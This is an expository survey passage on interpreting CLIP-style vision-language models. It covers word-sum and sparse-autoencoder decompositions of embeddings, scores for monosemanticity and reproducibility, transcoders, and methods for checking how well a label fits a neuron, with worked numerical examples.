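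The labels in these circuits probably make the features look more specific than they are. Ding and colleagues label a feature with the concepts that usually accompany its activation, but leave out any that GPT-5-nano didn't find in the picture being explained. A feature that responds to both red things and circles gets the label "red" whenever the picture has no circle. That is reasonable for explaining one picture, but a reader who sees only the finished circuit can't tell that the feature is polysemantic.

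## Splitting CLIP embeddings into sparse features

Researchers can also split an image's final embedding into features, regardless of which heads or neurons produced them. The embedding of a photograph of a dog on a beach might become 0.5 × "dog" + 0.3 × "beach". To get the list of features, researchers either choose a vocabulary of words in advance or train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns features from CLIP's vectors. Features learned by an autoencoder have to be named afterwards.

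### Sums of words

Bhalla and colleagues took the first approach with SpLiCE. They built its vocabulary from the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of images from the web. They removed near-duplicates. They also removed a phrase such as "birthday party" if its embedding was almost the average of the embeddings of "birthday" and "party", because the phrase would then add little to the two separate words.

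Let z be an image embedding and let the columns of C be the embeddings of the vocabulary, all after subtracting the means. SpLiCE looks for the weights w that minimise

$$\lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i\qquad\text{with every } w_i\ge 0$$

The first term measures how far the sum of words is from the embedding. The second penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues want the shortest list of words that comes close enough to z, but that list is hard to search for directly, so they use the standard substitute of penalizing the sum of the weights.

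If all the words were at right angles to each other, each word's weight would be its dot product with z, minus λ, or zero if that is negative. For example, if λ is 0.25 and a picture has dot products of 0.7 with "dog", 0.5 with "beach" and 0.2 with "hat", the weights are 0.45, 0.25 and 0. The cosine between the weighted sum and z is about 0.85, so the list has the right two words at the top but doesn't fully reproduce the embedding. Real words overlap, so "puppy" can take weight away from "dog".

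A penalty of 0.2 to 0.3 gives lists of 5 to 20 words, and Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30. They cite an earlier finding that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. Allowing negative weights made the sums slightly more accurate, but the lists matched human captions less well because the words with negative weights often named things not in the picture.

Besides objects, the lists can include terms for how a photograph looks and text that appears in it. The list for one MS-COCO photograph includes "blackandwhite bw", a phrase from web captions, and another list includes "macro shot". The list for a picture with a sign includes the text on the sign.

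Adding up the lists for all the pictures in a class gives a summary of the class. ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers come out as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together describe a black retriever with curly fur well. The list for monarch butterflies includes "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch photographs that Bhalla and colleagues checked do contain purple flowers. But the list for kimonos includes "doll", although every picture in that class shows a real person. Looking at the pictures was the only way to tell that "lilac flowers" came from the photographs and "doll" came from CLIP.

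### Why accuracy survives

To test the sums, Bhalla and colleagues used them in place of the original embeddings for zero-shot classification. With 20 to 35 words per picture, the results were:

| Dataset | Original embedding | Sum of words |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

ImageNet was harder because many of its classes are animal species such as the red-breasted merganser, which one or two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary helped considerably.

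The sums are not close to the original embeddings. By cosine similarity, they were often no better than sums of 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe this is because an embedding contains both the picture's meaning and non-semantic "noise", and that SpLiCE keeps only the meaning.

Zero-shot accuracy probably overstates how much useful information SpLiCE preserves. Zero-shot classification compares an embedding with the embeddings of class names, and SpLiCE builds its sums from the same kind of vector, so the sums preserve what this test uses. The part of the embedding they leave out may include noise, but it may also include textures, materials or other information that helps a trained classifier beat zero-shot CLIP.

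### Learning the features instead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no vocabulary. It takes a vector v from CLIP, computes the activations φ(v) of a long list of features, and tries to rebuild v from them:

$$\phi(v)=\sigma\big(W_{enc}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{dec}^{\top}\,\phi(v)+b$$

Each feature has its own row in the matrix W_dec, which is the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. In the simplest version, σ is ReLU, and training minimises

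$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1$$

over many pictures. This is nearly the same formula as SpLiCE's, with a non-negative sum and a penalty on large activations. The difference is that training also adjusts the feature vectors, where SpLiCE has to use the word embeddings it is given.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can separate the subjects of a polysemantic neuron. Suppose CLIP represents cats along (0.8, 0.6) and cars along (0.8, −0.6), so the first coordinate is high for both. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction receives a picture of a cat, v = (1.6, 1.2). If each activation is the dot product of v with the feature's direction, the cat feature gets 2.0 and the car feature 0.56. Reconstructing v from both features gives (2.05, 0.86), which differs from v. Keeping only the larger activation gives 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6), which is exactly v.

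A TopK autoencoder keeps only the K largest activations for each picture. It doesn't need a sparsity penalty because K sets the sparsity directly. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With K = 20 and a batch of 4,096 pictures, it keeps the 81,920 largest activations, so a picture of a crowded street can use 30 features and a picture of a plain wall can use 5.

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to rebuild the vector several times, using more of its list each time:

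$$\sum_{m\in M}\lVert v-\hat v^{\,1:m}\rVert_2$$

Here v̂ with superscript 1:m is the reconstruction from the first m features alone. In a list of 16 features, M might be 1, 3, 7 and 16. The first few features have to give a good reconstruction by themselves, which encourages them to represent broad properties and later ones to represent details.

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on photographs of plants and animals. They set the group sizes to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, they took the 16 pictures that activated it most and found how far down the taxonomic tree the species shown had their closest common ancestor. The average level was 3.3 for the first group and 4.1 for the last. The groups did not run strictly from broad to narrow, since the second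 was broader than the first.

### Which vectors to split

An autoencoder could learn from many of CLIP's vectors, but the final image embedding is the most convenient because it lies in the joint space. Pach and colleagues also used the class token's vector in the residual stream after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 of a ViT-L/14. Features from these layers can represent things the final embedding drops, but their vectors can't be compared with text directly.

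Another option is to use the image patches, which shows where in the picture a feature is active. Such a map can be misleading, because a feature labelled "dog" may respond to a patch of fur, or it may respond to the picture as a whole and happen to be active on that patch. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) distinguishes the two by enlarging a picture by one row and one column of patches and taking two crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. Nearly all the patches appear in both crops with the same pixels, but their positions and a few of their neighbours differ.

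A feature that responds to the content of a patch should be active on the same patches in both crops. To measure this, Ro and colleagues calculate how far the activation in one map would have to move, on average, to match the other map. They divide this distance by the diagonal of the grid of shared patches and average the result over the five pictures that activate the feature most. In a CLIP model with 14 × 14 patches, the crops share a 13 × 13 grid, whose diagonal is about 18.4 patches. A feature scores 0.33 on a picture if its activation moves six patches, and 0 if its activation stays on the same part of the picture.

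In the final layer of three CLIP models, most features had low scores, but separate groups of features had high ones. Removing low-scoring features from CLIP's vectors mainly affected fine spatial detail, while the high-scoring features carried information about the scene as a whole. This is related to a quirk of vision transformers, in which a few patch tokens, often in empty background, have very long vectors and hold information about the entire image. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the class token's attention to these tokens moved by 5.4 patches between the crops, while its attention to other tokens moved by 2.5. The patch where an image-wide feature is active is little help in working out what the feature responds to.

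### Naming the learned features

An autoencoder's features have numbers but no names. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, found that CLIP's text encoder can often supply them. They trained an autoencoder on the image embeddings of CLIP's ResNet-50 and gave each feature the word whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the feature's vector:

$$\text{label}(c)=\arg\max_{t\in V}\ \cos\big(p_c,\,T(t)\big)$$

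Here p_c is the feature's row of W_dec, T is the text encoder, and V is the list of 20,000 common words that CLIP-Dissect used. The method is much simpler than CLIP-Dissect because it needs no probe images once the autoencoder is trained. It describes what the feature contributes to the embedding, so the images that activate the feature can be used to check the description separately.

In the published examples, which Rao and colleagues chose from features with a high cosine similarity, the pictures fit the features' names well. A feature named "asleep" is active on sleeping animals of different species, and others respond to fog, sunglasses, stripes or the colour turquoise. Rao and colleagues also asked people whether the top pictures of a feature had a common subject and, if so, whether the name fitted it. For features with a lower cosine similarity, the common subject was harder to see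 and the name was less accurate.

A low cosine can mean that the right word is missing from the list or that the feature has no clear subject. A larger vocabulary would help only in the first case. In both cases the feature still exists, and someone can look at the images that activate it, but SpLiCE has to spread a property that isn't in its vocabulary over the nearest words or leave it out.

Rao and colleagues used the named features to build a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that decides using only a list of named concepts. It classified one picture as "ball pit" based on the features "colorful", "spheres" and "fence". The explanation is easy to follow, but its reliability depends on how accurately the features are named.

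### Does each feature have one subject?

Pach and colleagues devised a monosemanticity score to measure whether the pictures that activate a feature resemble each other. They run a large set of images through CLIP and rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Every pair of images then counts in proportion to the product of its two activations:

$$MS=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

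The ã are the rescaled activations, and s is the cosine similarity of the two images' embeddings from a separate encoder, usually DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. Under that formula, a feature active on only a few images could never score much above zero, so the reported scores must come from dividing by the total weight.

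Suppose a feature has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on two koalas, 0.5 on a bus and 0 on a bowl of soup. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the bus. The score is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 1.7, or 0.48. If the feature didn't respond to the bus, the score would be 0.9.

For Matryoshka autoencoders on the final embedding of a ViT-L/14, with K = 20, the results were:

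| Units | Number of units | Highest score | Average score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Features, same width | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| Features, 4 times as wide | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% |
| Features, 16 times as wide | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 77.6% |
| Features, 64 times as wide | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% |

The main table in the paper lists only the highest-scoring unit for each autoencoder, which makes the features look much cleaner than they typically are. The average scores, in the appendix, are still well above those of the original coordinates but far below the 0.8 or 0.9 of the best features. A perfect 1.00 probably belongs to a feature that is active on only a few nearly identical photographs. The widest autoencoder also has features with scores as low as −0.12, as expected if some are active on a handful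 of unrelated photographs.

Sparsity affects the average score more than width does. In one series of autoencoders on the same layer, the one limited to a single active feature per picture had an average score of 0.37 but explained only 31.3% of the variance. With 50 active features, the score fell to 0.07 and the variance explained rose to 74.9%. Pach and colleagues chose a limit of 20 as a compromise. Average scores also rose with depth, from 0.05 at layer 11 to 0.23 at layer 22, in autoencoders four times as wide as the layer.

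### What the comparison with the original layer means

The original units in this comparison are coordinates of the residual stream or of the final embedding, and there is no particular reason for a single coordinate to be meaningful on its own. Pach and colleagues didn't test ResNet channels or the hidden units of MLPs, where Goh, Ghiasi and their colleagues found interpretable neurons, so the result doesn't contradict those earlier findings.

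The score also makes it almost impossible for the original coordinates to do well. Suppose that a coordinate ranges from −4 to 4 and is close to 0 on most of 50,000 images. After rescaling to between 0 and 1, most images get about 0.5, so most pairs have a weight of about 0.25. Even if the top 100 images were all koalas, their 4,950 pairs would have almost no effect among more than a billion others, and the score would be close to the average similarity of any two images.

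At every layer, the original coordinates' scores average 0.0135 and hardly vary. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP instead of DINOv2, the coordinates all scored about 0.48, close to the average cosine of 0.47 that Liang and colleagues had found between arbitrary photographs. It is fair to mark a coordinate down for being half active on every image. But the score can't be used to tell whether the images that activate it most strongly share a subject, which is what people usually look at.

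### The user study

Pach and colleagues tested whether the score agrees with human judgement by putting 1,000 questions to 71 people on a crowdsourcing site. For each question, three people saw the 16 top pictures of one unit beside the 16 top pictures of another and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority choice agreed with the score in 79% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

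Agreement was about 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and at least 93% when they differed by more than 0.8. The researchers chose the pairs so that small and large differences were about equally common. Most scores are low, so two features picked at random would usually have similar scores, and agreement on such pairs would be well below 79%.

The study supports using the score to pick out the clearest features from thousands. People saw only the top 16 pictures, though, so their answers don't show whether pictures that activate a feature more weakly have the same subject. For neurons, they often didn't. The next section discusses further doubts about such measures.

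Pach and colleagues also checked whether the features duplicate each other. Among about 75 million pairs of features, only 16,000 shared any of their top 16 pictures. About 15,000 would do so if each feature's top pictures were picked at random from ImageNet's 1.28 million. This rules out wholesale copying, but ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures per class, so two features that both respond to koalas could easily have different top pictures.

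### Features that change between training runs

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and a second training run on the same vectors may produce different features. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five autoencoders with 4,096 features each on embeddings from SigLIP 2. For every two runs, they paired the features to maximize total similarity. The average cosine similarity between paired features was only 0.16.

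Most of the features, however, are rarely active. The 512 most active ones account for about 99% of total activation, and when Papadimitriou and colleagues compared only these, the average cosine was 0.92. If these 512 match equally well in the full comparison, the other 3,584 average only about 0.05, so they are nearly at right angles to the features they are matched with in another run.

So a label for a common feature probably describes something about the model, while one for a rare feature may describe an accident of training. This is inconvenient because rare features are often the interesting ones. For example, someone auditing a model might be looking for a feature for one particular person or symbol. Repeating the training and checking whether the feature comes back is an easy precaution.

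This instability arises because many different lists of features can rebuild the same vectors equally well. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) propose using concepts that people have labelled to judge which lists are plausible. They note that a concept bottleneck model trained on labelled concepts and a sparse autoencoder each produce a set of vectors to add up with non-negative weights, and that all the possible sums form a cone. Both methods therefore look for a cone, and differ only in whether labels or reconstruction determine its edges. The non-negative sums of SpLiCE's word vectors also form a cone.

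We can then check whether the labelled concepts lie inside the autoencoder's cone. Suppose an autoencoder has the features "stripes" at (1, 0) and "horse" at (0, 1), and the labelled concept "zebra" is (0.7, 0.7). The concept counts as recovered because it equals 0.7 × stripes + 0.7 × horse, even though no single feature stands for zebras. The number of features in the sum matters because, with enough features, the cone can cover the whole space, and any concept would then count as recovered. Rocchi and colleagues measure this along with several other properties, and report that autoencoders match labelled concepts best at intermediate settings. They treat the labels as a partial check, because people choose which concepts to label and an autoencoder may correctly find others.

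*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using class labels during training. Each feature can be linked to some classes, with a fixed total number of links across all features. Training rewards the autoencoder when the features active on a picture are linked to that picture's class. If 40 features are active on a picture of a Siamese cat and 30 of them are linked to "Siamese cat", the picture scores 0.75. On CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet pictures, the learned links agreed closely with an independent estimate from pictures outside the training set. The method removes the need to name features afterwards, but only for classes chosen in advance, so it gives up much of the reason for learning features.

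### Features for pictures and features for text

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on both images and texts almost never learn a single feature, such as one for dogs, that responds to both photographs and captions. They divided each feature's average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on texts. A feature that averages 0.09 on images and 0.01 on texts scores 0.9, and one that activates equally on both scores 0.5. In all four models they tested, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, nearly every feature scored close to 0 or 1.

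The modality gap explains part of this, but many of the features represent more than whether an input is an image or text. Their vectors are almost at right angles to the directions that separate images from text, so an image feature for dogs and a text feature for dogs can point in similar directions even though no input activates both.

Papadimitriou and colleagues look for such partners with a bridge score, which multiplies the cosine similarity between two features' vectors by how strongly the features are active together on matching images and captions. This also helps explain why Rao and colleagues' naming method works. The method compares directions, and would fail for most features if it looked for words that activate them.

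It is less clear whether the separation comes from CLIP itself or from how autoencoders split it up. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) did without the autoencoder and trained CLIP to produce sparse embeddings from the start. They changed the final projection of a ViT-L/14 to output 55,296 numbers instead of 768, and added a ReLU that sets the negative ones to zero. Without negative numbers, the terms of a dot product can't cancel out, so a picture and a wrong caption can have a similarity near zero only if they share few active entries. The ordinary contrastive loss pushes them towards this. After training on 2.2 billion pairs, about 365 of the 55,296 entries (0.66%) were active for a typical input.

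Forcing sparsity with a penalty or a TopK limit gave worse accuracy in small experiments, apparently because the vectors became sparse before the model had learned much. Lowering the cap on the multiplier in CLIP's loss made the embeddings sparser, though Qin and colleagues don't fully know why.

The sparse model averaged 75.6% on six general classification tests, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data. It was slightly worse on ImageNet (77.1% against 78.0%) and clearly worse at finding the right caption for a photograph (59.9% against 62.7%). Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model concentrates on a photograph's main subject, while captions often mention several subjects. The wider projection also adds 14% more parameters to the image encoder, so the comparison isn't quite even.

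Most of Sparse CLIP's features respond to both pictures and words, so one can name a feature by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and seeing which activate it most. A "British" feature responds to photographs of British money, buildings and food, and the words that activate it are mostly names of cities. Contrastive training therefore doesn't have to produce separate image and text features. But Sparse CLIP is a new model, and Qin and colleagues caution that findings about it don't carry over directly to existing models.

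Saved copies from different stages of training show that the features change what they respond to. Feature 40397 first responded to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Another went from eye make-up to conjunctivitis. Not all of the final features are monosemantic, since one responds to both dog roses and rose hips.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

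The autoencoders in the table above leave 22% to 33% of the variance in CLIP's vectors unexplained. This can have little practical effect. Qin and colleagues tested an existing autoencoder on a smaller CLIP model and found that using the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. As with SpLiCE, this doesn't show that the missing part is noise. Stępień and colleagues cite earlier work in which much of what autoencoders missed could be predicted from the original vectors, which would not be true of random error.

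Sparse autoencoders can also have a problem called absorption, in which a general feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature is active instead. For example, a dog feature might be inactive on poodles because a poodle feature already supplies the "dog" part of the vector. The pictures that activate the dog feature most strongly would all show dogs, so they wouldn't reveal that the label "dog" has exceptions.

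Autoencoders also describe only the vectors at one point in the network, without showing how CLIP computes them. For this, researchers use transcoders, the layer-imitating networks with which Ding and colleagues traced circuits. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied a version that covers all twelve MLPs of CLIP's ViT-B models. It computes sparse features z from the input of every MLP and predicts the output of MLP number *j* from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

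$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j} z_i\,W^{i\to j}$$

With 128 active features per token, the predictions explained about 85% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model, the dataset and the type of transcoder. The fit was worst in the middle and later layers of ViT-B/32, just before the last two. Gandelsman and colleagues had found the largest second-order effects of neurons in roughly the same layers, so the transcoder is least accurate for the MLPs that seem to matter most.

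Chatzoudis and colleagues then replaced the real MLPs with the predictions. Errors in one layer alter the input to the next, so they can build up. CLIP kept the most zero-shot accuracy when they made the replacement only in later layers or only for the class token.

Each prediction is a sum over layers, so one can calculate how much each layer contributes. For image patches, most of the contribution came from the same layer's features. For the class token, it came from many layers, although keeping the four most important of the twelve was enough to recover the original accuracy. These shares describe the transcoder and may not describe CLIP. The transcoder can compute something in layer 2 and send it straight to layer 9, even if CLIP builds it gradually in the layers between. The transcoder also doesn't imitate the attention heads, which have most of the direct effect on the embedding.

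## Checking whether a label fits what the neuron does

A label can fit every picture that strongly activates a neuron and still be wrong. For example, the label "dog" is wrong for a neuron that responds to other dogs but not to poodles. Checking a label therefore also requires pictures that activate the neuron weakly or not at all, and a measure that compares the label with all the pictures.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and only the first three activate the neuron. Recall is the share of activating pictures that a label fits. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) works as in Network Dissection but counts whole pictures instead of pixels.

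| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall because both fit all three activating pictures. Anyone who looks only at the top pictures is measuring recall, and would have to accept "animal", or even "photograph". The two people who judged CLIP-Dissect's labels saw only ten top images per neuron, so some of the labels they accepted may be too general. Precision gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, and only IoU ranks "pet" above the other labels.

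### A procedure

A reasonable check of one label goes like this:

1. Take a random sample of pictures that played no part in finding the label.
2. Have people, or a model other than the one that produced the label, mark whether the label applies to each picture. They shouldn't see the activations.
3. Calculate the correlation between the marks and the neuron's activations. For a feature that is simply on or off, IoU also works.
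4. Repeat the calculation for a broader label, a narrower one and an unrelated one.
5. Look at the pictures where the label and the neuron disagree.

A correlation of 0.2 means little without rival labels to compare it with. The best method in the human study described earlier achieved about the same correlation, so it is more useful to check whether "animal" or "dog" does better than "pet". The disagreements often suggest the next label to try.

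A random sample may contain almost no pictures that activate a rare neuron. One can add more of them, but each picture must then be weighted by the number of pictures it represents. Suppose 100 pictures in a collection of 100,000 activate a neuron, and someone checks 50 of these and 500 of the rest. The label fits 45 of the activating pictures and 5 of the others. Without weighting, the IoU is 45 / 55, or 0.82. But each activating picture represents 2 pictures and each of the others about 200, so the label fits an estimated 90 of the 100 activating pictures and 999 of the others. The estimated IoU for the whole collection is therefore 90 / 1,099, or 0.08.

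### Testing the measures themselves

Every check of this kind compares two lists with one entry per picture: the neuron's activations and marks for how well the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues found that 19 published evaluations work this way. The evaluations differ in the measure used to compare the lists, the source of the marks, the choice of pictures, and whether each entry stands for a whole picture or a smaller piece, such as a pixel.

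Researchers compared 18 measures of how well a label fits a neuron. They started with neurons whose best label was known, then altered the marks showing which pictures match that label. The missing labels test removes a random half of the positive marks, as if the label were too specific. The extra labels test adds positive marks to random pictures until there are twice as many, as if the label were too general. Either change should lower the score, so a measure passes if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. The researchers required this both for real neurons in vision and language models and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

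They also took neurons with known concepts, mostly output neurons, and scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept. The last column below measures how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Real neurons passing, missing labels | Real neurons passing, extra labels | Ranking of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
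| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Only the last five passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It always ranks labels in the same order as IoU because it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over every possible cut-off for the marks. AUC is the probability that a random picture that activates the neuron has a higher mark than a random picture that doesn't.

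Most of the failures happen because the neuron is rarely active. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 pictures activate a neuron, and a label fits those 5 and 5 others. The label and the neuron agree on 99.95% of the pictures, so accuracy is almost the same as for a perfect label, but IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. In the simulations, when a neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall could detect the extra marks.

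Correlation passes on a random sample but fails when half the sample consists of top inputs, a common shortcut in work on language models. The researchers tested this with 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. If a neuron responds only to Siamese cats and other cats appear in 1% of pictures, 25 random pictures have only a 22% chance of including another kind of cat. If none is included, the label "cat" scores as well as "Siamese cat".

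Oikarinen and colleagues call passing the two tests necessary but not sufficient. The result doesn't seem to depend on the artificial way they spoiled the marks, since replacing the random extra marks with those of a real broader category gave almost the same results.

### Why cosine similarity works here but fails in CLIP-Dissect

Cosine similarity did very well in these tests but was by far the worst way to choose labels from CLIP's scores, because the two uses compare the activations with different numbers. The table below shows the invented neuron from the description of CLIP-Dissect again, with marks from people added. It assumes that only the terrier is on a leash.

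| Picture | Activation | People, "dog" | People, "leash" | CLIP, "dog" | CLIP, "leash" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Poodle | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Bowl of soup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Cosine with the activations | | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with the activations | | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

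People rate the pictures of the street and the soup zero for "dog", so these pictures don't affect the cosine, but CLIP's background level of 0.20 lowers it.

Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean, which removes the background level. "Leash" now only ties with "dog", because CLIP's scores for both words rise on the same two pictures. Changing the measure can't fix scores whose scale differs from word to word, so Linear Explanations adjusts SigLIP's scores first.

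Cosine similarity can also fail even when the marks are perfect, if the neuron is always at least slightly active. Adding 10 to every activation in the table lowers the cosine for "dog" from 0.99 to 0.86 and raises the cosine for "picture", which fits every image, from 0.70 to 0.97. The correlation for "dog" stays at 0.98. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying on cosine similarity for this reason, so correlation is the safer default.

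### Where the marks come from

Existing annotations are convenient, but they cover only what somebody decided to annotate, and even those can mislead. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked at the features that best matched the attribute "orange upperparts" in a collection of bird photographs. Three of the top four pictures were annotated as lacking this attribute because the birds were orange on their underparts instead. Those annotations were correct, so the label was slightly wrong. In another case, a bird with a striped breast was annotated incorrectly.

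Pictures can be generated to test any label, but most of the other pictures that fit the label aren't marked as fitting it. CoSy, for example, counts pictures generated from the label as positive and ordinary pictures as negative, even though some of the ordinary ones also fit. Such evaluations therefore use measures that aren't affected by these missing annotations, but those measures can't detect labels that are too specific. If a neuron responds to all dogs, generated pictures of Dalmatians will activate it more than random pictures almost every time, so "Dalmatian" will get a nearly perfect score. LINE's 97% on this benchmark may also include labels that are too specific.

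Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating precision from generated pictures and recall from existing ones, then calculating F1 from both. Another option is to have a separate model mark all the pictures, including the ordinary ones.

### Grading CLIP's labels with CLIP

Using a model to produce the marks takes little work, but the check becomes circular if the same model chose the label. Suppose the spiderweb neuron from the earlier example, which was labeled "spider", responds to 20 pictures of webs. People find a spider in 12 of them and in 5 pictures without webs, so the IoU for "spider" is 12 / 25, or 0.48. If CLIP associates webs with spiders so strongly that it marks all 20 webs and the other 5 pictures as "spider", the IoU becomes 20 / 25, or 0.80.

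Even when CLIP scores how well new pictures match a label, the label can still fail the test, because the neuron's activations don't come from CLIP. Testing on new pictures therefore catches labels that fitted a few top images by luck, but not errors that CLIP makes consistently. A correct label can also score low because of an error by CLIP, for example when the label contains a number.

Using a different model to grade labels helps to the extent that its errors differ from CLIP's. SigLIP was trained on different data with a different loss, but it also learned from captions, and its captions of webs probably mention spiders too. Image generators have a similar problem, because a prompt for a spider will often produce one in a web, which activates the web neuron. DINOv2 learned without captions, which avoids this problem but also means it can't be used to check whether a word applies. It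 can only measure whether pictures resemble each other, which is how *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses it. People remain the best check on a label that CLIP produced, at least for a sample of neurons, provided they also see pictures that don't activate the neuron.

### Predicting activations from a description

A stricter test is to predict from the label how strongly the neuron will respond. Researchers have long done this for language models by having one model describe a neuron and another predict its activations from the description. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the method to sparse autoencoders for image models:

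1. Train an autoencoder on the vectors of single image patches.
2. Divide each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5, a model that generates text about images, caption every square.
3. Take the ten pictures that activate a feature most. Give a language model the captions from five of them, with the feature's activation on each square from 0 to 10, and ask what the feature responds to.
4. Give the language model this description with the captions from the other five pictures and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation on all 160 squares.
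5. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of an autoencoder type, an image model (DINOv2, an ordinary vision transformer or SigLIP) and a set of photographs. The average correlation over the features they examined ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the combinations. One feature, whose description was about green vegetation, had a correlation of 0.76, but most results were much lower. Shuffling the captions lowered the average for one combination from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the squares show.

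A feature that is easy to interpret can still get a low score, because the caption may have left out the relevant texture, or the language model may have written a vague description or predicted badly from a good one. LLaVA also receives its images through a CLIP encoder, so some of CLIP's weaknesses may affect the captions. Half of the test pictures are top pictures, and this kind of sampling failed the extra labels test. The problem may be smaller here because a top picture also has squares without the concept.

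The researchers compared the language model with 16 people who did the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. The people's predictions had average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 with the real activations, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model's. The model also tended to predict well on the same pictures as people did (r = 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging, but it rests on 14 pictures and two features that are both easy to name, so it is weak evidence that the score would rank a thousand features as people would.

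### Why the measures disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also calculated six standard measures for each of the 27 combinations, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and the monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the pictures that activate a feature. None of the six correlated strongly with the predicted-activation score. Only three pairs of the six measures had a correlation beyond ±0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from the one expected. For instance, the sparser autoencoders had more nearly identical features, although sparse features are supposed to point in distinct directions.

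This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier user study by Pach and colleagues, in which people's choices agreed with the monosemanticity score 79% of the time, because the two studies measured different things. The people in that study only compared sets of top pictures, without describing the features or predicting anything. A feature for stripes might respond to zebras, shirts and road crossings, which look quite different, yet "stripes" would predict its activations well. Conversely, a feature's top pictures could all be koalas even though it doesn't respond to most other koalas. "Koala" would then be a poor label, although the pictures are alike.

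The two studies also seem to have calculated different scores. Chiaburu and colleagues used the published formula, which keeps the scores of rarely active features close to zero. Their averages lie between 0.0004 and 0.106 and are lowest for the sparsest autoencoders. On DINOv2, the original coordinates scored higher than the autoencoder's features (0.060 against 0.050), although the features were better at predicting activations (0.35 against 0.28). The formula favours a coordinate that is half active on every picture, because every pair then gets some weight.

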